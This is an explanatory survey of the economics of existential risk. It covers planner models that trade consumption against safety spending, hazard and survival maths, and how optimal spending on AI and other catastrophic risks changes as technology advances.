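# Optimal Safety Spending as Technology Advances: The Economics of Regulating Existential Risk

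## The planner's choice between consumption and safety

The economics of existential risk studies how much a society should give up, and when, to make its own destruction less likely. Better technology lets a society produce more each year, but it may also make it easier for the society to wipe itself out with an engineered disease, a nuclear war or an AI system that nobody can control. The society can protect itself by spending on precautions or by leaving some dangerous inventions unused, but both leave it with less to consume. A poor society that spends heavily on safety goes without food and medicine, while a rich one could reduce the risk to everything it has by giving up a few luxuries. So the right amount to give up may well change as a society grows richer and its technology becomes more dangerous.

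In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) define an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. A war that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors eventually recovered.

### What the planner weighs

Economists study the question by imagining a planner who sets policy for the whole society to maximise its expected discounted welfare. The planner counts the danger to everyone, including people not yet born, while a laboratory's owners might weigh their profits against only the danger to themselves. The planner's choice is a benchmark against which to compare what governments and firms actually do.

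The technology level, A, is the most society could consume if it spent nothing on safety. The safety share, s, is the fraction of A that society gives up for safety, so consumption is C = A(1 − s). For example, if the world could consume $100 trillion of goods a year with no safety spending but consumes $97 trillion, then A is $100 trillion and s is 3 percent.

The safety share includes restrictions as well as spending. A ban on a profitable but dangerous production process reduces consumption just as a disease-monitoring programme does, but the loss doesn't appear in any budget, so the real safety share is hard to measure. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that about $100 million a year was being spent specifically on reducing existential risk as of 2020, roughly a millionth of world output. They think the true figure is probably far higher, because the estimate leaves out consumption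 lost to regulation and because many precautions against extinction also guard against smaller disasters and are paid for under other names.

Three more ideas determine how the planner values what she gives up and what she protects.

Discounting means giving less weight to welfare the later it comes. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, welfare 35 years from now counts about half as much as welfare today, and welfare a century from now about 14 percent as much. The rate, ρ, may reflect impatience or the chance that some unavoidable natural disaster ends everything first. It applies to welfare, not money. An extra dollar in a richer future is also worth less because the people who receive it need it less.

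The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the standard formula, the welfare from one more unit of consumption is proportional to C to the power of minus γ, where C is consumption. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much as before if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, welfare in any year never exceeds 1/(γ − 1), however rich people become, on a scale where death scores zero and life at a consumption level of 1 is barely worth living. Much of the later theory depends on this ceiling.

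The value of a statistical life is the sum a population would pay for small cuts in mortality risk that together save one expected life. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, that value is $10 million. Economists also value a single year of life by dividing the welfare of a year by the welfare of one more unit of consumption. With γ = 1.5 and a consumption level of 9, the year yields welfare of 4/3 and an extra unit of consumption yields 1/27, so the year is worth 36 units, four times what the person consumes in it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their simulation's numbers to give this ratio of four for the present day. It roughly matches an estimate of about five for the United States in 2019, which they adjusted up for growth since then and down to include other countries with dangerous technology.

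For each future date, the planner multiplies welfare by its discount weight and by the probability that civilisation survives to that date. She chooses the path of the safety share s that maximises the sum of these products. A higher safety share at any date lowers welfare at that date but raises the probability that civilisation survives to each later one.

### Hazard and survival

The probability of survival depends on the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time at a given moment, if civilisation has survived until then. Summing the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative risk, X, and the probability of survival is e^(−X).

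*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) gives an example from a model of AI regulation. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative risk of 0.12. The chance of catastrophe within the year is 1 minus e to the power of −0.12, or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard matters only if civilisation has survived the previous months. The difference is negligible for small risks but substantial for large ones. For example, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39.

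A hazard that looks tolerable in any one year becomes unacceptable if it persists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard in their simulation at about 0.1 percent a year, to match a figure from the climate economist Nicholas Stern. If the hazard stayed at that level, the chance of catastrophe would be 10 percent over a century and 63 percent over a millennium, and the chance of surviving ten thousand years would be about 1 in 22,000.

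A society can survive for ever only if its cumulative risk stays finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. Three hypothetical societies all begin with a hazard of 1 percent a year. In the first, the hazard never changes. In the second, it equals 1 percent divided by (1 + t/100) after t years, so it eventually declines like 1/t, halving by year 100 and falling to a tenth of its initial value by year 900. In the third, it declines exponentially, by about 1 percent of its current value each year.

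| Path of the hazard | Survival to year 100 | Survival to year 1,000 | Survival to year 10,000 | Survival for ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls like 1/t | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0 |
| Falls exponentially | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |

On the 1/t path, each doubling of elapsed time brings a hazard about half as large for about twice as long, so every doubling adds about the same amount of cumulative risk. That risk grows without limit, which makes eventual catastrophe certain. On the exponential path, the hazard falls fast enough that cumulative risk never exceeds 1. Survival doesn't require exponential decline, since a hazard that falls like t^(−κ) also keeps cumulative risk finite for any κ above 1. Someone living in year 100 could not tell from the survival odds so far which path her society was on.

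"For ever" needs a qualification, because these models cover only catastrophes that people cause. Trammell and Aschenbrenner leave out natural ones, citing an estimate that puts the risk from them below 1 in 870,000 a year.

The planner maximises discounted welfare, not the chance of surviving for ever. At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, welfare two thousand years from now has almost no effect on her choice. A policy can therefore be optimal for her and still make eventual extinction certain. Once the policy is known, economists can work out whether it does so from the path of the hazard.

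### State risk and transition risk

A hazard rate measures how likely the catastrophe is at a given moment, without specifying the cause. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accrues with time spent in a given condition, from transition risk, which comes from moving to a new one and which he called step risk. Most of the later economics uses this distinction.

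The slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) give knowing how to build nuclear weapons as an example of state risk. Each additional year that states have this knowledge is another year in which a war could start. Their examples of transition risk include building an AI system whose effects are unknown but immediate. The system either turns out to be dangerous when its makers switch it on or it does not, and waiting ten years to do so does not by itself change the odds.

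The same technology can pose both a state hazard and a transition hazard. In Gan's model, an AI system already in use poses a state hazard every month because each month gives it new chances to act against its developers' intentions. Training a stronger system poses a transition hazard, which depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly. Stopping all development would eliminate the transition hazard, but the state hazard would continue.

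How total existential risk divides between state risk and transition risk remains an open empirical question. *State vs. step risk*, a topic page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, associates natural dangers with state risk and man-made ones with transition risk. Since man-made dangers make up most of the total, it infers that most existential risk lies in transitions. Its asteroid example fits this pattern, since the danger is natural and the chance of an impact by 2030 exceeds the chance of one by 2029. But nuclear arsenals are man-made, and their danger also accumulates year after year, so the inference is hasty.

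### What a choice of policy adds

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with a model in which the hazard depends only on technology. Each technology level carries a fixed danger and society passes through the levels in turn, so a planner has nothing to decide. Either the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for survival to be possible, or catastrophe is certain. The model gives no reason to expect the better outcome. If technology has raised the hazard until now, as many people believe, it can look naive to hope that it will later lower it. The philosopher David Thorstad has raised this objection to the idea of a "time of perils", a dangerous period that humanity need only get through. He argues that its proponents have mostly asserted that the danger will pass, with little defence.

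One possible reason is that policy is endogenous, meaning that the model derives it from the planner's aims and constraints instead of taking it as given. The hazard now depends on both the technology level and the safety share, and the planner adjusts the share as circumstances change. Growth gives her two reasons to raise it. People who already consume a lot lose little welfare when they consume slightly less, and the future she is protecting has become more valuable. So the hazard may fall over time even if every technological advance would raise it at an unchanged safety share. Trammell and Aschenbrenner work out when this happens.

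If a model assumes that precautions improve by a set amount each year, whatever inventors are doing, safety can fall behind when technology speeds up. An endogenous policy responds to that change. This responsiveness is also the assumption that most deserves suspicion, because the conclusions about survival now depend on somebody actually choosing well.

### From pollution to extinction

Economists were slow to study a planner who can change the odds of disaster. *Global Environmental Risks* (1998) points out that most models of choice under uncertainty treat probabilities as fixed. People in those models can learn about the odds or insure themselves, but they cannot make the harmful event less likely. Insurance is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to collect the payout.

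Models in which the planner can change the probability of disaster came from environmental economics. Cropper (1976), in *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects*, had in mind radioactive waste and the erosion of the ozone layer by aerosols and supersonic aircraft. In her model, pollution does no harm until it crosses a threshold, whose location the planner does not know. Society's welfare then drops to its level at zero consumption. The planner divides a fixed budget between consumption and cleanup, much as planners in later models choose what share to spend on safety. Each extra unit of consumption adds to pollution and so raises the probability of disaster.

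Ordinary pollution models of the time had a single best long-run level of pollution. Cropper found that hers could have two, one with little consumption and pollution and an unstable one with more of both. Once pollution is past the most likely position of the threshold, each further unit adds less to the danger than the one before, so a small cleanup reduces the danger only a little. The best long-run outcome can therefore depend on how much pollution there was at the start.

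This kind of disaster was reversible, since society could bring pollution back down. Cropper also studied an irreversible one, in which society mines a resource of unknown size and consumption falls to zero for good once the resource runs out. Impatience gives the planner a reason to extract now, while the chance of running out gives her a reason to wait. The strength of the reason to wait depends on the ratio of welfare to the welfare of one more unit of consumption, which is the value of a year of life from earlier in this section. Even so, in one of Cropper's cases society uses up any given amount of the resource sooner than it would if it knew how much there was.

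Clarke and Reed (1994), in *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse*, studied an irreversible environmental catastrophe whose risk stays the same or rises as pollution becomes more concentrated. Cropper had treated the threshold for disaster as random and redrawn at every moment, so a given level of pollution stays dangerous for as long as society remains there. In Tsur and Zemel's *Accounting for global warming risks* (1996), the planner instead does not know the exact level that triggers the disaster. A level that society has already reached without harm is then presumably safe, and the danger comes from going higher. Tsur and Zemel found a range of pollution levels at which the best policy is to remain at the current level, emitting greenhouse gases only as fast as nature removes them, whereas a planner who ignored the risk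 would move toward one particular level from any starting point. This danger is close to what Bostrom later called a transition risk, while the danger in Cropper's model is what he called a state risk.

The literature had no general answer to whether the threat of collapse makes a planner more careful, and *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2010) explains why. If a fishery may collapse anyway, the fish left in the sea are worth less, so the threat works like a higher discount rate and encourages people to take more now. If taking less makes collapse less likely, the threat also encourages restraint. When the stock collapses outright and the planner can influence the odds, either effect may be stronger. Polasky and colleagues found that the threat clearly favours caution when the disaster only slows the stock's growth and the planner can affect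 its probability, though they relied on a simplified model in which the benefit of a harvest is proportional to its size. Extinction resembles outright collapse, so a planner who expects civilisation to perish next century whatever she does has less reason to protect it this year.

The environmental work continued, and *Resource Management Under Catastrophic Threats* (Tsur and Zemel, 2021) reviews its spread into large numerical models of climate change. Meanwhile, growth economists, including Charles Jones in 2016 and Aschenbrenner in 2019, studied threats to human life. In their models, the danger comes from technology, which also produces the wealth that pays for protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner contrast their work with studies of disasters that destroy a fixed proportion of consumption, in which rich and poor societies would give up the same share of their consumption to avoid the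 loss. If a disaster would destroy everything, the share a society would give up depends on how rich it is.

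## How much to spend on safety at a given moment

Jones (2025) studies the simplest form of the planner's problem, with one danger and one decision, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He assumes that society will develop advanced AI in any case and asks what share of its income it should spend over the next decade or so to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. The catastrophe either happens at the end of that period or never does. In the basic version, the planner cares only about people already alive, so the answer shows how much safety is worth to a purely selfish population.

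### The one-period rule

The planner maximises welfare during the period plus the welfare she expects afterwards:

u(A(1 − s)) + (1 − δ(s)) × V

Here u is the welfare from consumption, and V is the discounted welfare people will get from the rest of their lives if they survive. Time is measured in periods, so δ(s) is the chance of catastrophe over one period. This chance falls as the safety share s rises.

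Raising s by a small amount costs the planner A × u′(C) per unit of s, where u′(C) is the welfare from one more unit of consumption. It also lowers the risk at the rate −δ′(s), and each reduction in risk saves that fraction of V. At the best s, the cost and the gain are equal:

A × u′(C) = −δ′(s) × V

Multiplying both sides by s and dividing by C × u′(C), with C = A(1 − s), gives Jones's rule:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ(s) × V/(C × u′(C))

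The left side is the ratio of safety spending to consumption. On the right, η is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. η is multiplied by the risk itself and by the last factor, the value of remaining life as a multiple of what a person consumes.

Jones first applies the rule using rough numbers he considers cautious. US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, and the average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. He assumes that the risk from AI is 1 percent over the next two decades and that the effectiveness of spending is 0.01, which means that 1 percent more spending would lower a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8 percent of GDP on safety.

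How much to spend depends mostly on the value of life. At $10 million per life, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance of death, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over twenty years, the $100,000 comes to 5 or 6 percent of income a year. That would be the most worth paying if the money removed the whole risk. It probably wouldn't, so the rule also includes the effectiveness of the spending.

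### From the rule to a number

The rule doesn't yet give an answer, because everything on its right side changes with s. To solve it, Jones has to say how the risk responds to spending. He assumes that without any spending the risk is δ₀, that spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and that each further year's worth of GDP removes the same fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left. If the period lasts T years, then

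δ(s) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(Ts)

In his baseline, the risk is 1 percent, half of it is removable, spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable part, and the period lasts ten years. The formula then becomes 0.5% + 0.5% × 2^(−10s). Spending 10 percent of GDP a year for ten years totals one year's GDP and lowers the risk to 0.75 percent. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625 percent, and no amount of spending would lower it below 0.5 percent.

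Jones sets γ, the curvature of utility, to 2. He also lowers the value of life, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. After discounting at 1 percent a year, remaining life is worth about 122 years of consumption instead of 180.

With these numbers, the best share of GDP to spend on safety is 15.8 percent, and the remaining risk is 0.67 percent. This share is much higher than 1.8 percent because effectiveness at this point on the curve is 0.275, compared with 0.01 in the rough case. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

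| Change from the baseline | Best safety share | Remaining risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
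| The period lasts 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |

Better safety measures can call for less spending. If spending a year's GDP on safety would remove 80 percent of the removable risk instead of 50 percent, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because there is soon little removable risk left. If it would remove only 20 percent, the best share is also below 15.8 percent, because each dollar reduces risk too little to justify spending as much.

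Nobody knows the right values for the model, so Jones solved it 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, and the fraction of it that spending could remove ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Spending a year's GDP would remove between 0 and 99 percent of that removable part. The value of a life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period ranged from 5 to 20 years. Every value in each range was equally likely. The best share of GDP to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the draws and zero in 33 percent. When the initial risk could be as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent, and the best share was zero in 13 percent of the draws.

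Averaging the best share from each draw doesn't give the best share for a planner who doesn't know which draw is true. Each draw's best share assumes that the planner knows the values in that draw. A real planner has to choose one level of spending for all the possibilities, and the first dollar is worth spending if its average benefit across them exceeds its cost. So although the best share is zero in a third of the draws, this doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that she should spend nothing.

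### When the best amount is zero

The best amount to spend is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's model, this happens when the risk is small or when little can be done about it. The planner should spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 percent. The planner should also spend nothing at a risk of 1 percent if only a tenth of that risk can be removed, or if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable part.

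Jones's formula implies that spending stops in the baseline when the risk, δ₀, falls to about 0.24 percent, though he doesn't report the exact cut-off. At that risk, the benefit of the first dollar, 6.93 × 0.5 × δ₀ × 122, equals one dollar. The 6.93 is ten times the natural logarithm of 2 and measures how fast the removable risk falls when spending begins. His simpler approximation replaces 6.93 with 5, which raises the cut-off to about 0.33 percent. With either figure, optimal spending is very sensitive to risk in this range. No forecaster can tell a risk of 0.2 percent from one of 0.5 percent, yet the planner should spend nothing at the lower risk and 8.3 percent of GDP at the higher one.

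### A problem with the units

Spending 15.8 percent of GDP on safety costs more than it is worth. Over ten years, it costs 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. That reduction is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP, since remaining life is worth 122 years of consumption and the model treats GDP and consumption as the same. The cost is therefore almost four times the benefit. By Jones's figures, even removing all of the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 of a year's GDP.

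The mismatch appears to come from the length of the period. In the risk function, ten years of spending add up, so 15.8 percent a year counts as 1.58 years of GDP. But the welfare sum includes the loss from lower consumption for only one year, while V includes each later year separately. If the planner gives up consumption for ten years, the loss should be about ten times as large. The March 2025 version of the paper has this problem, and the slides Jones presented in August 2025 use the same formula and numbers.

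With the error corrected, the first dollar spent on safety in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best safety share is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent. The rough case's figure also shrinks, because its 1.8 percent is a share of one year's GDP, or 0.18 percent a year if society spreads the cost over a decade. The averages from the random draws are also too high because they come from the same equation.

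Jones's conclusion can still be right if the risk is larger than he assumed. The risk enters his formula only as a multiplier, so for a ten-year period his results hold at ten times the stated risk. The best safety share is 15.8 percent when the risk is 10 percent, and 8.3 percent when it is 5 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates may not refer to the next ten years, but someone who applied them to that period would get shares as large as the paper's. Someone who believed the risk was 1 percent would need a different argument for spending, such as concern for future people or a more optimistic view of how effective the spending would be.

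### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea for the paper from the pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 percent of GDP in 2020 as people stayed home and businesses closed in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. He reasons that if that risk justified such a loss, a risk from AI at least as large might justify a similar effort.

If justified spending is proportional to the risk, a 1 percent risk would justify about 13 percent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 percent a year for a decade. That annual figure is well below 15.8 percent but still a huge sum.

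Jones is cautious about the analogy. The pandemic was short, and he sees little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he used an early estimate of 0.44 percent for the mortality rate and estimated that Americans would have given up 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, which no policy available in 2020 could have achieved.

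There are other reasons for caution. The 0.3 percent is roughly the share of the population that died despite the precautions, but the value of the precautions depends on how many more people would have died without them. People could also see that staying at home reduced contact with the sick, whereas nobody has comparable evidence on what a dollar of AI safety spending does. The pandemic does show that a rich country will accept a large loss of income when its people believe their lives are at stake, but far fewer people believe this about AI.

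### Counting future people

Future generations are easy to add to the model because their welfare adds to V, but it is hard to decide how much that welfare should count. Jones makes the modest assumption that the planner cares about one future generation, equal in size to the present population. Each of its members counts twice as much as a living person, because a newborn has a whole life ahead and the average living American is about 40. This triples V and raises the best safety share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. With the units corrected, it raises the share from zero to about 2.7 percent.

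Many philosophers would give the future far more weight. If counting future people made survival a hundred times as valuable, a planner following the corrected formula would spend about 40 percent of GDP every year for a decade to remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, which few voters would accept.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object to longtermism, the view that making humanity's long-term future go well deserves special priority. If future generations never existing would be an overwhelming moral loss, they argue, then governments should impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in risk. Governments might have to cut pensions and medical care, or build underground colonies whose residents never leave. No democratic government could sustain such a policy, so Shulman and Thornley argue for more safety spending using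 the cost-benefit analysis that US agencies already apply to roads and pollution, counting only American lives.

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's published estimates of the risks over the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people, is 17 percent. If the risk is the same in every decade, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. At least five in nine people would die, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

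Next they put together a package of measures for the decade, including prototype vaccines, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit as follows.

1. A 0.1-point reduction lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, which saves 181,500 lives on average in a population of 330 million.
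2. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years, as if all the benefits came at the end of the decade and all the costs at the start, reduces this to $646 billion.

Shulman and Thornley chose these assumptions to be unfavourable to their case, and the benefit still exceeds the cost. About 80 percent of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, a discount rate of 3 percent and the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

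They think such a policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one. They also leave room for concern about the future, saying the government should build refuges to help humanity recover from a disaster if citizens are willing to pay for them. A longtermist could reply that governments can give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone else. Jones's single extra generation is one example, and governments already spend money on behalf of people not yet born.

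### How much safety a dollar buys

Jones uses similar values for a life and similar risks to Shulman and Thornley, and neither case for spending depends on counting future generations. They differ greatly on how much each dollar reduces the risk. Neither source makes this comparison, but it can be worked out from their figures. A year's GDP in Jones's slides is about $30 trillion, so $400 billion is about 1.3 percent of it. On his baseline curve, that sum lowers the risk by about 0.0046 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same money to lower it by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about 22 times as much. If the comparison instead uses Jones's average over the whole first year's GDP, a quarter of a percentage point for $30 trillion, the ratio is 30.

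Part of the gap arises because the papers count different dangers. Shulman and Thornley include three, with a combined risk of 1.85 percent, while Jones includes one, with a risk of 1 percent. Shulman and Thornley's package removes a share of the initial risk about 12 times as large as the same spending removes in Jones's model. Shulman and Thornley also count catastrophes that leave billions of survivors, which are probably easier to prevent than extinction.

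Neither figure comes from measurement. Jones chose a round number in the middle of a wide range. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about our own. They claim that their package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, which they call a low bar. It may be, but the thought experiment makes the claim more vivid without adding any evidence for it.

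Their evidence is strongest for pandemics. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. At that rate, cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the yearly cost of their pandemic measures. This argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. But pandemic measures account for about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion total in their itemised list, and AI safety and governance for at most $10 billion. So even if the package works as well as they expect, that would be little evidence of what large-scale spending on AI safety would achieve.

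The two assumptions could both be roughly right, because they describe different amounts of spending. Jones sets his curve by considering how much risk an entire year's GDP would remove, and the curve's shape then determines how much the first few billion dollars remove. On that curve, the first $400 billion removes less than 1 percent of the removable risk. If a few cheap measures provide most of the benefit, the true curve is much steeper at the start and flatter later. In that case, the first $400 billion could be well worth the money even if most of the next $10 trillion would be wasted.

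The assumed effectiveness of spending matters more than whether the risk is 1 percent or 2 percent. With the units corrected, the first dollar isn't worth spending at either risk under Jones's assumption, but it returns several times its cost under Shulman and Thornley's. Their package would cost about 0.13 percent of GDP a year, though, so it supports a far smaller budget than Jones's 15.8 percent. Jones ends his slides with a more modest figure than his model's, saying that a third of 1 percent of GDP, about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. His baseline doesn't justify that amount once the units match, but it would if the first dollars were about two and a half times as effective as he assumes.

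### Why dangers can't always be judged one at a time

Both papers approve spending on safety if its benefit is larger than its cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, show that when a government faces several dangers and the safety measures are expensive, it can be a mistake to apply this test to each danger separately and pay for every measure that passes.

In the simplest example, society would consume 1 unit today and 1 unit at a later date if there were no disasters. Two disasters are certain to happen between those dates unless society averts them, and each one halves later consumption. Society can avert either disaster by giving up 35 percent of its consumption at both dates. With γ = 2 and no discounting, welfare at each date is minus 1 divided by consumption.

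| Choice | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

Society would give up as much as 40 percent of its consumption to avert either disaster while the other remained, so each measure, at a cost of 35 percent, is worth taking on its own. But the best choice is to avert only one. After paying for the first measure, people have less to consume, so they feel a further sacrifice more. They also face a better future, so protecting it is less urgent. They would now give up only 33 percent of their remaining consumption to avert the second disaster, which is less than the measure costs.

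The same example shows why the other dangers matter even when society can do nothing about them. If there were only one disaster, people would give up at most 33 percent to avert it. The second disaster raises that maximum to 40 percent, because it would leave people poorer and make each remaining unit of consumption more valuable.

In their full model, disasters strike at random and can recur. Martin and Pindyck find that, measured in units of welfare, the benefits of averting disasters add up while the costs multiply. Choosing the best single measure and then adding others can miss the best policy. In one case with γ = 2, people would give up half their consumption to avert the first disaster, and averting it costs one third. They would give up three eighths to avert either of two others, which cost one fifth each to avert. If society could avert only one disaster, it should choose the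 first. Averting all three is better still, but the best policy is to avert only the second and third.

Small measures cause the same problem if there are enough of them. Suppose there are many disasters, and averting each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should then avert only about 17 of them if γ = 2, and about 6 if γ = 4. The ordinary test works for every measure only when γ = 1.

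Martin and Pindyck also tried their method on seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. With γ = 2, society should avert major epidemics, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. With γ = 4, it should also avert a climate catastrophe, but no longer bioterrorism or storms. They assume a climate catastrophe is rare but severe, and a higher γ gives more weight to severe losses.

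This matters little for a package that costs 0.13 percent of GDP a year, so Shulman and Thornley can safely use the ordinary test. It would matter for budgets as large as Jones's. If reducing the risk from each of AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war required 15.8 percent of remaining income, society would give up 40 percent of its income altogether, and the third programme would hurt far more than the first.

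These disasters reduce consumption, but people survive them. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, add pandemics that kill part of the population and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. Using a value of a statistical life equal to seven times lifetime consumption, they find that society would permanently give up about 10 percent of its consumption to eliminate pandemics like the 1918 influenza, if these occurred on average once every fifty years. About 40 percent of that willingness to pay comes from the background threat of economic slumps.

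They also warn against multiplying the value of a statistical life by a whole population, as Jones, and Shulman and Thornley, in effect do. Economists estimate that value from people's choices about very small risks, such as the extra pay that workers want for a slightly more dangerous job. Multiplying it by the US population gives about $3,000 trillion, nearly four times the present value of US GDP over the next 40 years. No society could pay that much, so the method overstates what people would give up when millions of lives are at stake. Cutting the value from seven times lifetime consumption to three roughly halves the willingness to pay to avert pandemics. Shulman and Thornley's package can still justify its cost after a cut of about that size, because on their most cautious assumptions it breaks even at about $4.3 million per life.

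The risk of a second disaster that would kill everyone makes averting the first less valuable, because the people saved from one may die in the other. A second disaster that would make people poorer has the opposite effect. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50 percent chance of ending civilisation. Removing one raises the chance of survival from 25 to 50 percent, and removing the other as well raises it to 100 percent, so the second measure does twice as much good as the first. If each danger has only a 1 percent chance, the two measures are almost equally valuable. At risks that small, paying for one measure affects the case for the other mainly by leaving people with less to spend.

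## How the best safety share changes as technology advances

Jones's planner decides once, at a fixed level of wealth and danger, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner decides continuously as technology makes society both richer and more dangerous. They find that the planner should at first sacrifice no consumption for safety, and later sacrifice a growing share of what society could consume. The hazard rises in the first phase and falls in the second. Whether it falls fast enough for civilisation to have any chance of lasting depends on the curvature of utility, γ.

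### The model

The model is easier to follow in terms of the fraction consumed, x = 1 − s, which makes consumption C = A × x. The technology level, A, grows at a constant rate g whatever the planner does. She chooses only x, not which inventions arrive or when.

The hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the general level of danger. The hazard elasticities, α and β, are the percentages by which the hazard rises when A and x, respectively, rise by 1 percent. This is a model of state risk because the hazard depends on how advanced technology is, not on how fast it is advancing. Trammell and Aschenbrenner restrict the elasticities in three ways, each of which is a claim about the world.

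They assume that α is above zero, so new technology makes the world more dangerous if people keep consuming the same fraction of what they could. With α = 1, doubling the technology level doubles the hazard. This assumption accepts much of the pessimists' view. If technology made the world safer by itself, explaining why the hazard might fall wouldn't require a theory of policy.

They also assume that β is above 1, which means safety spending has diminishing returns. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of possible consumption removes 19 percent of the original hazard, the second tenth removes 17 percent, and the last tenth removes only 1 percent.

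The third restriction, that β exceeds α, matters most. Replacing x with C/A turns the hazard into δ̄ × A^(α−β) × C^β. Because α − β is negative, the hazard falls if technology advances while consumption stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology at unchanged consumption halves the hazard. So a society can always make itself safer without becoming poorer, by devoting everything it gains from new technology to safety. If β were no larger than α, this would never work, and society could eliminate the hazard only by letting consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

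This restriction is an assumption and could be false. Suppose a future technology let anyone make a lethal virus with cheap equipment. Policing everyone might cost more than all the growth since the invention, leaving people unable to have both their grandparents' standard of living and their grandparents' safety.

Welfare at each moment is u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or the logarithm of C when γ is 1. The planner discounts future welfare at rate ρ.

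### The condition for the best safety share

The planner needs to know what she would lose in a catastrophe. This loss, v, is the discounted welfare she expects from now on if civilisation survives the present moment. It plays the same role as V in Jones's one-period rule, but it covers the whole future and accounts for how well she will choose later.

At each moment she picks the x that makes u(Ax) − δ(A, x) × v as large as possible. The first term is welfare now, and the second is the expected loss from a catastrophe now. At the best x, the welfare from consuming slightly more equals the expected loss from the extra danger:

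A^(1−γ) × x^(−γ) = δ̄ × β × A^α × x^(β−1) × v

Multiplying both sides by x makes this first-order condition much easier to read:

C^(1−γ) = β × δ × v

If people consume 1 percent less, they lose welfare in proportion to the left side. The hazard falls by β percent, and the size of that reduction times v, its value per unit, gives the right side. If the right side is smaller than the left even with no safety spending, the planner spends nothing.

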